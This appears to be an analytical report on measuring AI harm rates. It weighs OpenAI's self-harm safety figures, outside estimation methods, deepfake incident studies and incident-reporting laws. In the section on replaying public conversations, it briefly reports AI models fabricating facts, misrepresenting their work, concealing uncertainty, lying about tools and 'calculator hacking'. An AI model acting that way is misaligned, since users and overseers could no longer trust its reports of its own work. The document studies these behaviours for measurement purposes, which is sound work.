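The simplest way to judge a safety fix is to measure the rate before and after it. OpenAI did this for its October 2025 update to GPT-5, and also measured the update in two other ways. The table shows how far each measure of bad replies fell:

| | Real use | Difficult test conversations, automated grader | Difficult conversations, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
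| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |
| Compared with | GPT-5 of August 2025 | Previous GPT-5 | GPT-4o, an older model |

All nine figures show an improvement, so the update very probably had an effect, but the size of that effect is less certain. OpenAI used the same detailed guidelines to train the model and to grade it, so the automated scores may partly reflect how well the model learned the guidelines. The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check. They showed smaller falls, though the clinicians compared the updated model with a different model and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

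Difficult test conversations can exaggerate an improvement when developers choose them from an older model's failures. OpenAI built the hard prompts in its GPT-6 Astra card around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose two equally safe models each fail on a random 10% of prompts, and a developer builds a test from the first model's failures. The first model would pass none of the prompts, and the second would pass about 90%. For a fair comparison, the developer would need to choose prompts without looking at either model's answers.

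The figures for real use avoid this problem but have others. When OpenAI introduced the new model, it also made crisis hotlines easier to reach, rerouted sensitive conversations and added reminders to take breaks. A before-and-after comparison measures the combined effect of everything that changed, including users' behavior and any natural fall in the rate after an unusually bad period.

An improvement may also not last, and a company that measures a fix only once would miss a later rise. In the separate series that Williams and colleagues published, the rate at which ChatGPT encouraged emotional reliance was about two and a half times as high under GPT-5.4, in March 2026, as under GPT-5.2. This is compatible with the 80% fall, because the two series cover different models and may use different criteria.

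A comparison series can remove some of the other influences. Suppose a new filter targets self-harm, and the rate of self-harm violations falls from 10 to 4 per 100,000. Over the same weeks, the rate of harassment violations, which the filter doesn't touch, falls from 60 to 48. Harassment fell to 80% of its earlier rate, which gives an estimate of the other influences. Self-harm fell to 40%, so the filter is estimated to have halved the self-harm rate (0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5). This assumes that both rates would have changed by the same proportion without the filter. The method suits a filter better than a retrained model, because retraining can change behaviour in every category at once, leaving no unaffected category for comparison.

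The strongest design is a randomised trial, in which the provider gives the fix to a random half of its users and measures both halves over the same weeks. News events, seasons, grader changes and shifts in usage then affect both halves equally. Unlike a replay, a trial also captures how people respond to the new model over a whole conversation.

For rare violations, a trial would still need millions of graded replies in each group. The provider would also have to withhold from one group a fix that it expects to protect people, which is hard to justify when the fix concerns suicide and easier when it concerns a minor fault such as needless questions. If the provider can't switch everyone over at once anyway, it can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing at random who gets the fix first and comparing the groups until everyone has it.

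## Estimating rates from outside the provider

Only a provider can run a trial on its own users or draw a random sample of their private conversations. Researchers, journalists and most regulators have to use public information. They can combine published figures into an estimate, divide incident counts by a rough proxy for usage, or test a model on conversations people agreed to share.

### A question, two estimates and a grid

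Mengesha and colleagues begin by turning their template of subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe (SORT) into one question: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" Their main case covers conversations in which US users seek support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They ask in how many of these conversations per year the chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them.

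A question can easily be too narrow for the data. If this one covered only teenagers who died by suicide, few database entries would match it fully, but many would match in part, such as those about adults or suicide attempts. Mengesha and colleagues treat partial matches far outnumbering full ones as a sign that the analyst should widen the question.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using the best evidence available:

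| Tier | Evidence | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the number, such as mandatory crash reports |
| 2 | Proxies | Several partial sources together give an estimate |
| 3 | Expert judgement | No data support even a rough estimate, but experts can give a plausible range |
| 4 | No estimate | The experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

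An outside estimate of an incident rate is only as reliable as the weaker of its two parts, the estimate of harm and the estimate of usage. Incident databases give only a minimum for harm, because the recorded cases must have happened but others may have gone unrecorded.

Finally, the analyst works out whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure rose or fell. The two directions give four classes, each with a suggested response:

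| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Escalating: act urgently |
| Exposure falling | Receding: continue as before | Concentrating: protect those still exposed |

If the data don't establish the direction of both exposure and harm, the case is "unclassifiable". This fifth outcome keeps analysts from reporting a guess as a trend. But it also includes some cases that deserve a warning, because the software that assigns the classes counts any change of less than about 5% as flat and labels every case with a flat trend "unclassifiable". If use of a mature product grew by 2% while its harms doubled, the software would give the case the same label as one with no data, although the written definition of "Escalating" includes steady exposure.

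The method works best when either the incident count or the usage figure is reliable. For automated vehicles, Mengesha and colleagues took crash counts from reports to the US road-safety regulator, which show 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated mileage from industry totals and Waymo's announcements, at 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5.

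The 2025 mileage estimate depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles. Mengesha and colleagues averaged two figures, 49% (its share of miles up to May 2025) and 68% (its share of crash reports). Using crash reports to estimate miles assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors, which is a questionable assumption in a study of crash rates. With 49% alone, the 2025 rate would be about 4.4 per million miles, and with 68% about 7.5. Both are below 9.4, so the fall looks real, but its size is uncertain.

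### Rebuilding the self-harm estimate

No public source counts the conversations in which chatbots respond badly to suicidal users, so this case uses proxies. An estimated 53 million Americans used a chatbot in an average week of 2024, and about 158 million did in 2025. Among ChatGPT's weekly users, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to the weekly totals and multiplying by 52 weeks gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

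For the share of bad replies, Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published test results for whichever model was ChatGPT's default at the time:

| Period | Assumed share of bad replies |
|---|---|
| January 2024 – July 2025 | 60% |
| August – September 2025 | 20% |
| October – December 2025 | 8% |

In 2024 the share is 60% throughout, which gives 2.4 million bad conversations. In 2025, about 44% of the conversations fall in January through July, 20% in August and September, and 36% in the last three months. The average share is 0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.36 × 8%, or about 33%, which gives 4 million bad conversations.

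Harm per unit of exposure fell to 33 ÷ 60, or about 0.56 of its earlier level. (The paper inverts this division, printing it as 3/1.7, but gives the right answer.) The number of users and the 0.15% cancel out of this ratio because they are in both the harm and the exposure for each year. The whole fall comes from three test scores and the dates on which OpenAI changed its default model.

The incident databases add little because they contain too few cases to raise the minimum close to 2.4 million. Under the procedure, the analyst is also supposed to abstain when a database has fewer than three full matches in either year, and the AI Incident Database had only two for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless cite the increase in matches as consistent with their estimate.

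#### What the 58.6% means

The software gives this case a weight of 58.6% for "Mitigating", 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "Escalating". It calculates these weights by treating each of the four estimates as uncertain, drawing random values many times and classifying each draw. Mengesha and colleagues chose an uncertainty factor of 2 for harm, meaning the true number has a 95% chance of lying between half and twice the estimate, and a factor of 1.5 for exposure.

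Under these assumptions, about 82% of the draws are classed as "Mitigating" and 14% as "Escalating". The software then subtracts the chance that harm per exposure rose from the chance that it fell, which leaves about 69%. It divides that 69% between the two classes in their original proportions and assigns the rest to "unclassifiable". The resulting 58.6% for "Mitigating" is a deliberately cautious score, and it is lower than the model's probability that the rate fell.

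The software also draws harm and exposure independently, even though both estimates use the same user numbers. If America had 20% more chatbot users than assumed, both estimates would be too low by the same proportion and their ratio would still be right. If the factor of 2 for harm already includes the uncertainty about users, removing the double counting raises the weight for "Mitigating" to about 80%.

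This makes the result look stronger only if random error is the main problem. The three test scores may not describe ordinary conversations at all, which is a much bigger worry.

#### Hard tests and ordinary conversations

OpenAI warned that error rates on these deliberately difficult tests don't represent average traffic. Its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes such tests as closer to a "worst case". The test conversations are typically very long, and their earlier turns contain bad replies from past models.

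This wouldn't matter for the trend if the tests exaggerated every model's failures by the same factor, because the factor would cancel. The best available check suggests that they don't. Williams and colleagues published both kinds of result for four later models, using a different set of hard prompts:

| Self-harm failures | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 5.1% | 7.2% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
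| Real use, per 100,000 replies | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, failures on the hard prompts fell by about 75%, while failures in real use fell by 34%. The real-use figures are based on few cases, so chance could explain part of the gap. Even so, an outsider who had only the hard prompts would have overestimated the improvement in real use.

OpenAI's tests also change. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), dated 27 October, compares the August and October versions of GPT-5. The GPT-5.1 addendum scored the same two models again sixteen days later:

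| Share of self-harm tests failed | August model | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal intent, 27 October | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Suicidal intent, 12 November | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Requests for instructions, 27 October | 19.5% | 11.0% |
| Requests for instructions, 12 November | 14.2% | 5.7% |

In the October results, the update nearly halved failures in conversations about suicidal intent, but in the November results it made no difference. Extending the series into 2026 would have raised another problem. OpenAI later reported self-harm failures of 12.6%, 7.7% and 10.5% for the Instant versions of GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, but these scores don't show whether failures in ordinary conversations also fell and then rose.

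Two figures allow a rough check on the assumed rates of unsafe replies. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts in about 50 of every 100,000 messages in autumn 2025, and Williams and colleagues found 5.6 unsafe self-harm replies per 100,000 in GPT-5's real use over roughly the same months. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 11%, which lies between the 20% and 8% that Mengesha and colleagues assumed. This is mildly reassuring, but the two figures cover different models and use different criteria. The check also doesn't test the most important assumption, the 60% rate for GPT-4o, which was the default model before August 2025. Mengesha and colleagues apply this rate from January 2024, although GPT-4o wasn't released until May of that year.

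#### Which conclusions survive

The table below replaces the doubtful assumptions one at a time. It takes the growth in exposure as threefold throughout.

| Assumption | Harm per exposure, 2025 ÷ 2024 | Growth in bad conversations |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 0.56 | 1.7 |
| As in the paper, but other chatbots (a third of use in 2025) didn't improve | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| No improvement until October, then the 65% fall that OpenAI estimated in real use | 0.77 | 2.3 |
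| No improvement until October, then the 52% fall that clinicians found | 0.81 | 2.4 |

Even if ChatGPT improved only as much as in the last row and its competitors did not improve at all, the ratio would be about 0.87. The conclusion that harm per conversation fell therefore holds unless GPT-5 was at first much worse than GPT-4o or other chatbots got worse. The size of the drop is uncertain across a wide range, and "by nearly half" is at the optimistic end.

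The rise in exposure is the most robust finding. It would disappear only if suicidal users had made up at least 0.45% of all users in 2024, three times the later share. The rise in the total number of bad conversations is less robust because, on the paper's figures, it would disappear if that share had been 0.25%. OpenAI published only one figure for the share, from October 2025, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it was stable as ChatGPT's audience grew.

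The yearly totals also hide a reversal. Under the paper's assumptions, bad conversations rose from about 280,000 in January 2025 to 640,000 in July, then fell to roughly 130,000 in December, about the same as in January 2024. The statement that "absolute harm is increasing" leaves out that harm ended the year at less than half its starting level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a spike and reversal within a period. The monthly figures are no more reliable than the test scores behind them, but they show that the reported increase depends largely on the choice of a calendar year as the period.

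The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million shouldn't be quoted as measurements. They apply a failure rate from worst-case tests to every chatbot in America. They also count only users who show explicit signs of planning or intent, although the question covers anyone seeking support over suicidal thoughts.

### Attacks that nobody counts

Mengesha and colleagues also tried their method on AI-enabled cyberattacks against large financial firms, but could estimate neither harm nor exposure. Verizon's yearly report on data breaches records 117 breaches at financial organisations with at least 1,000 employees in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of most of the affected organisations is unknown. Breaches in this unknown group rose by 244, more than three times the recorded fall among large firms,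 so the true number at large firms could easily have risen.

No source separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't, so the team assumed that practically all sophisticated attacks now do. The assumption is reasonable, but it turns a question about AI into a question about cybercrime in general. For exposure, the team needed the number of attempted attacks, which is as hard to find as the number of attempted frauds with cloned voices.

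The evidence on harm is a little better for investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. But 2025 is the first year for which the FBI reported how many complaints mentioned AI (about 4,400), so that number has no earlier baseline. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud report it to an official body or a Better Business Bureau, which would make the true number of victims about 20 times the number who report.

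The classification of this case depends on the measure of exposure. Security companies report that deepfake attempts have increased between fourfold and fourteenfold, depending on the kind of attack and the year. If attempts aimed at Americans grew by a similar factor, each attempt became less likely to succeed, and the case is "Mitigating". If the analyst instead divides by the number of American adults online, which has barely changed, the risk per person rose by about half. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, but they decline to classify the case, which is the right decision because both denominators are defensible and give opposite results.

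A case without deliberate attackers, on wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, was also "unclassifiable" because state and local police don't publish how often they run searches. There are a few known wrongful arrests a year, while seven federal agencies alone ran about 60,000 searches over several years. Police could easily supply their search counts, unlike the number of scam attempts, which nobody can provide.

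### Counting stars instead of deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues used a weak denominator in their study of deepfakes. They took 296 incidents from the AI Incident Database, covering March 2017 to September 2025. For exposure, they used GitHub stars on eight popular tools for swapping faces or cloning voices. People click stars to bookmark a software project or show approval of it. The study discounted older stars with a half-life of 24 months, so 1,000 stars from two years ago counted as 500.

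A GitHub star measures interest in a tool, not use of it. Someone may star a project and never install it, or make thousands of fake videos without a GitHub account. The index also ignores commercial apps and online services. Grok produced millions of sexualised images around the start of 2026, but that use would have added nothing to this denominator because it did not require GitHub.

The team didn't simply divide incidents by stars. They fitted a model that predicts each month's incidents from the star index, Google searches for "deepfake" and a smooth curve over time, and then studied what the model failed to predict:

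excess = log(recorded incidents ÷ predicted incidents)

An algorithm for detecting lasting shifts identified a jump in the excess in March 2022, and the excess stayed higher for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfake risk moved permanently from a dormant phase to an "endemic" one. They link the jump to the release of the face-swapping tools Roop and FaceFusion.

The date is fragile. When they varied the half-life in a separate check, the main break fell in February 2022 or September 2021. In a finer division of the same data, the excess doesn't rise clearly above average until January 2023:

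| Period | Incidents per month | Excess (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 – June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 – September 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| October 2021 – December 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| January 2023 – January 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
| February – September 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

The division into three periods, with its break in March 2022, was more stable across the algorithm's settings. But the finer division fits better with Roop as a cause. Roop can't have caused the March 2022 break, because the paper's appendix describes it as the tool behind a viral explosion in 2023, a year later.

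The last row of the table shows that incidents reached their highest level in 2025, yet the excess returned almost to zero. Abraham and colleagues take this to mean that incidents per unit of tool availability were back at their baseline, though they allow that the denominator may simply have grown faster than the numerator. Neither reading follows, because an excess near zero means only that incidents were close to the model's prediction, and that prediction includes a time trend that curves upwards. If the model measures time in years, as the size of its coefficients implies, it predicts more than four times as many incidents in mid-2025 as in mid-2021 for the same number of stars and the same level of public interest.

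The study also tests whether new laws and platform rules reduced deepfake incidents. The clearest success it reports is a TikTok policy from August 2020, after which the excess fell sharply (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests). But the database then recorded only about one deepfake incident every four months, so the three months compared on each side of the policy would contain about one incident on average. That is far too few incidents to show that the policy worked, whatever the p-value. The paper relies heavily on this result for its broader argument that platform rules succeed where international agreements fail.

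Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their phases describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per deepfake. GitHub stars can't show whether a given deepfake became more likely to hurt someone. Their full six-phase scheme labels the period since March 2022 "Endemic Mitigated", but the main text calls it "Endemic Unmitigated" because no intervention has been shown to work. The finding that recorded deepfake incidents rose from a few a year to more than ten a month, and stayed high, still holds because it needs no denominator.

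### Replaying public conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation has a new model answer the openings of old conversations, which normally come from private logs. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, tested whether public conversations could replace those logs. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations.

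Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had newer OpenAI models write the final reply, and graded the results in 19 categories of misbehaviour. Because they could see the real rates, they could measure how wrong an outsider's estimate would be. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was roughly threefold or less, so an estimate for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be about 3 or 30. Williams and colleagues report an average error of 2.44-fold for their version of this test, compared with 1.75-fold for a replay of recent private conversations.

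That result is surprisingly good, given that the conversations are two or three years old and two thirds of them contain at most two user messages. The rates of different misbehaviours span four orders of magnitude, so an outsider with a threefold error can still tell common problems from rare ones. The replay also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, a behaviour that didn't exist when people wrote the original conversations.

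The replay is much less useful for tracking change. It correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Errors that affect both models equally cancel in such a comparison, so the low score means that many errors differ between models. Most of OpenAI's rates change by less than a factor of three from one model to the next, and an outsider would often get the direction wrong.

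#### Where the replay breaks down

Sheahan and Carroll marked six categories as most relevant to agents, and the average error in these was about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably account for much of that gap. Across all 19 categories and five models, 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11, so only about five were further off. The replay is still least dependable for the problems that users meet most often, because the six categories include fabricated facts, misrepresented work, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools, the four most common misbehaviours that Williams and colleagues measured in GPT-5.4's real use.

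Even these results come from ChatGPT, where agents do only a small part of the work. WildChat has almost no conversations in which a model edits files or runs commands over many steps, so there is little reason to expect replaying its conversations to predict how often a coding agent deletes someone's data.

Outsiders would face two further handicaps. First, they usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which reveals some kinds of dishonesty. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories across five models rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but estimates of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. Second, outsiders would normally reach a model through the API, which may lack some of ChatGPT's safety systems, so they could count bad replies that ChatGPT's users would never see. Sheahan and Carroll ran their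 replay with all of those systems and didn't measure this effect.

The threefold figure also applies only to OpenAI's models, and WildChat came from people using those models. But Sheahan and Carroll also ran 10,000 of the conversations through 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated test built on invented scenarios, and their rankings on the two tests were nearly identical (a correlation of 0.97).

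This is good evidence that both methods measure something real about the models, perhaps just their general quality, as Sheahan and Carroll suggest. It isn't evidence about rates, because nobody compared the results with real use at the other companies. The judge is an OpenAI model and may also favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

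A replay could still fix the weakest step in the self-harm estimate, which is taking failure rates from worst-case tests. Researchers could find the WildChat conversations in which users mention suicidal thoughts and have GPT-4o and its successors answer them, for as long as OpenAI offers the older models. If such messages were as common in WildChat as in ChatGPT, a million conversations would contain at least 500, enough to distinguish a failure rate of 60% from one of 20%. People who agreed to have their conversations published may have written about suicide less often, or less frankly, than people who expected privacy. But their conversations would still be closer to ordinary use than those OpenAI chose because its models had handled them badly.

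## What laws and companies disclose, and what a published rate should contain

Providers rarely publish the numbers needed to calculate an incident rate, so outside researchers have to rely on test scores and web traffic. Several laws now require AI companies to report their worst incidents to a government, but neither the EU's rules nor California's require them to report how much people used the system.

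### Reporting duties in December 2026

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline after the company learns of the incident | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or an irreversible disruption of infrastructure | No individual reports |
| EU Code of Practice | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | No individual reports |
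| California's SB 53 | All frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | A yearly anonymised summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 72 hours | No individual reports |

The AI Act's *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to report an incident to the market surveillance authority (the body that polices product safety) in the country where it happened. The start date of this duty is less clear. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed most obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

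However, the Omnibus postponed only parts of the Act's third chapter, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* therefore lists incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. The reporting duty may have little effect yet, because the postponed parts include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk.

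The Omnibus also exempts systems that were on the market before the new dates, unless their makers significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. As companies replace old systems, more incidents will become reportable. If the share of systems covered rose from 10% to 50% over a few years, reports would rise fivefold even if safety and use stayed the same.

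Some reports will go to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Office alone now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI within very large online platforms, with some exceptions under the Omnibus. National authorities must also notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could assemble an EU total, but Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to consolidate or publish the reports.

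The rules for general-purpose models are already in force, and the Omnibus didn't delay them, according to National Law Review. Providers must report serious incidents, and the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its signatories describe the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the root cause. They also report related patterns, which can include near-miss data, but they don't report how many people used the model.

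The number of reports under the Code won't equal the number of incidents. Signatories may add similar incidents to the report on the first one, which lowers the count. Each serious incident can also lead to an initial report, updates every four weeks and a final report. The law firm act legal complains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the Commission's template has no clear field for marking which of these a report is, so a careless analyst could count one incident several times.

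In California, developers and members of the public report incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Each report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests (statute text at Counsel Stack). The Office's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, but CalMatters (2025) points out that it won't identify the models. Without knowing whose incidents they were, readers couldn't calculate any company's incident rate, even if they knew its usage. California may also accept a federal reporting standard instead of its own, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*.

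The totals will probably be too small to show trends anyway, because California set its thresholds so high. If the Office received two reports one year and five the next, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports New York's 72-hour limit. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If states ever require usage figures, these auditors could check them.

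The OECD's common reporting framework is meant to help countries collect comparable information, but it isn't a law. The European Commission says it aligns the AI Act's reporting with the framework where possible. Santoro wrote in April 2026 that neither the OECD nor the EU had yet solved the denominator problem. Wei and Heim also list China as having reporting duties, but its 2023 rules require companies to tell the government about illegal content, not about harm.

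### How a careful company can look worse

The EU deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents may have nothing to report. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by requiring signatories to check police reports, the press, social media and incident databases, but the official record then has some of the same biases as news coverage.

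Suppose two chatbots each handle 100 million conversations. The first harms 2,000 people, and its developer finds 10% of the cases. The second harms 1,000, and its developer finds 50%. The first developer reports 200 incidents and the second reports 500, so the safer chatbot looks two and a half times as dangerous as the other.

A usage figure wouldn't fix this, and it would give companies another number to manipulate. In this invented example, a provider starts with 1,000 known incidents in 100 million conversations:

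| What the provider does | Incidents | Conversations | Incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 100 million | 10 |
| Adds harmless AI answers to a search page | 1,000 | 200 million | 5 |
| Stops counting cases in which the user broke its terms | 700 | 100 million | 7 |
| Searches less, and finds half as many | 500 | 100 million | 5 |
| All three | 350 | 200 million | 1.75 |

Together, these steps cut the rate by more than 80% without making anyone safer. Each step could have an innocent explanation, which makes manipulation hard to prove. The provider could also calculate its rate per user, per conversation and per message, then publish whichever fell most.

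Companies in other industries have exploited loose definitions. Wei and Heim describe US states that exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules. Companies then didn't report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Carmakers under investigation for defects denied that the defects existed, and one later recalled cars for the problem it had denied.

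Some of these tricks are easy to block. A regulator can require a separate rate for each product, so that a new search feature can't dilute the chatbot's figures, and can fix the denominator before anyone has seen the results. If a provider grades a random sample of replies, doubling the sample makes the rate more precise without raising it, so the provider isn't penalized for checking more. A more sensitive grader still finds more violations, so the provider also has to correct for what its graders miss.

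### Separating learning from punishment

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine industries along seven dimensions, including who receives reports, whether reporting is compulsory and whether near misses count. The first dimension is the policy goal, which can be to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable for them. They find that few systems do both, because people who fear a fine are reluctant to volunteer information.

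Aviation separates incident reporting from enforcement. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collects voluntary reports from pilots and other staff and removes their names. The regulator mostly can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. US railways copied the design, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, given how fiercely they compete.

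In the EU, the same authorities receive incident reports and enforce the rules. The European Commission states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal thinks it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their global turnover, although the Commission says it prefers technical discussions with companies.

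For measuring rates, the best arrangement is probably two reporting channels. One would be compulsory and cover deaths and other severe harms, with penalties for hiding an incident but not for reporting one. A clear definition and several independent sources can make such a record nearly complete. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US aviation regulator learns of 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, with at least ten other systems supplementing its main one. If AI records were that complete, the share of incidents reported could rise by at most a tenth, and most of any increase in the count would come from more incidents occurring.

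The second channel would accept confidential reports of near misses. Nobody should use its totals to rank companies, because companies would respond by reporting less.

### Should companies have to disclose usage?

Santoro argues that denominators should be required because regulators can't otherwise compare companies or tell whether safety is improving. He also expects pressure from insurers, some of which have asked regulators to let them limit their exposure to AI claims. A company that can show a low incident rate should find insurance more easily than one that can show only that it followed its procedures.

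Santoro also argues that the choice of denominator implies a view about who is responsible. For example, measuring harm per risk score directs attention to the software's developer, while measuring harm per AI-assisted decision also directs it to the clinician who accepted the advice. Regulators therefore have a reason to choose the unit themselves or to require more than one.

Companies can object that usage figures are trade secrets. CalMatters notes that redacting documents on these grounds is already common in AI. The objection has some merit for detailed figures, which could show a rival which products are growing. It is weaker for headline totals, which companies often announce when they are favorable. California already requires companies that test self-driving cars to report their mileage, and this hasn't stopped them from competing.

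A regulator can't keep a company's usage secret if it publishes both the incident count and the rate. For example, 420 incidents at a rate of 3 per million conversations means 140 million conversations. But the regulator can show how the rate changed using only growth factors, which don't reveal the totals. If incidents grew 1.5-fold and usage 2.4-fold, the rate fell to 1.5 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.63 of its earlier level. The company could give its totals to the regulator in confidence, and the regulator could publish the 0.63.

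Counting messages poses little privacy risk because it reveals nothing about what anyone wrote. Counting only risky occasions is more intrusive, because a person or a program has to classify conversations about suicide or illness. But OpenAI has done this and published only the overall shares.

Santoro wants healthcare rates broken down by race, gender and insurance status, which would need sensitive data about patients. The Omnibus allows more companies to process such data to detect bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. European law may therefore permit some of these breakdowns, but it doesn't require anyone to produce them.

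The cost of counting usage depends on the company. A provider that bills customers by the token already counts its usage, but a small clinic may have no record of which decisions involved AI. Developers of open-weight models can't count use on other people's computers. A sensible rule would apply to large providers first and cover only the services they run themselves.

The objection about false precision is harder to answer. If a company knows of only 3% of the harms it causes, dividing the known harms by an exact number of messages gives a rate that looks precise but is about 33 times too low. But withholding usage data doesn't prevent bad rates, because researchers and journalists already divide incident counts by poorer denominators, such as web traffic or GitHub stars. The better remedy is to require an uncertainty interval with each rate and an estimate of how many incidents the company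 misses, and to forbid rates based on complaints alone.

On balance, there is a strong case for requiring companies to disclose data to a regulator, but a weaker one for publishing every figure. Comparisons between companies are the least reliable use of the data, because two chatbots can attract very different users. Comparing a company with its own past avoids much of this problem.

### Per use or in total?

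A regulator with good figures may find that the incident rate is falling while the total rises. In Mengesha and colleagues' rough estimates for chatbots and self-harm, conversations with suicidal users rose from 4 million to 12 million and bad ones rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the rate fell from 60% to about 33%.

If the failure rate had stayed at 60%, there would have been 7.2 million bad conversations in the second year. Growth in use therefore added 4.8 million, and better models prevented 3.2 million. People who judge safety per use credit the developers for the 3.2 million, while those who judge it in total see 1.6 million more bad conversations than the year before.

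One argument for using the rate is that growth also brings benefits. On the same figures, conversations that went acceptably rose from 1.6 million to 8 million, and a cap on the total would have prevented many of them. One argument against it is that companies have some control over their growth. A company that triples its audience before fixing a known fault has chosen to expose more people to it.

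A cap on each company's total would also discourage safer products. Suppose a chatbot that fails in 10% of risky conversations takes over a million such conversations from a rival that fails in 30%. The safer company's total rises by 100,000 failures, but the two companies' combined total falls by 200,000. The rate is therefore a better measure of a single product, while the total makes more sense for all products combined.

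Neither figure shows whether people would have been better off without the technology. Mengesha and colleagues note that a full analysis has to consider net harm, after subtracting any harm that AI prevents by replacing something worse. The 8 million extra conversations would include about 2.7 million failures at the second year's average rate. If those users would otherwise have called a helpline that fails 5% of callers, there would have been 400,000 failures, so the growth in use would have greatly increased harm. If they would have talked to nobody, and half of them would have suffered as much as from a bad reply, there would have been 4 million cases of harm, so the growth would have reduced it.

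| Decision | Figure needed |
|---|---|
| An engineer checks whether a fix worked | Failures per risky occasion |
| A hospital chooses between two products | Rate for patients like its own |
| A helpline plans its staffing | Total number of people harmed |
| A regulator considers a wider release | Rate × planned use, compared with the harm from what AI would replace |
| An insurer sets a premium | Rate, cost per incident and how losses cluster |
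| A government prepares for a catastrophe | Neither a rate nor a total is enough |

The last row is different because a catastrophe may happen only once. After a billion uses without one, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 per billion. If people use the system 10 billion times the following year, a rate at that limit would produce about 30 catastrophes. Having had no catastrophes is therefore little reassurance when use is growing quickly. Even if one had occurred in the first billion uses, the 95% interval for the expected number over that much use would run from about 0.03 to 5.6.

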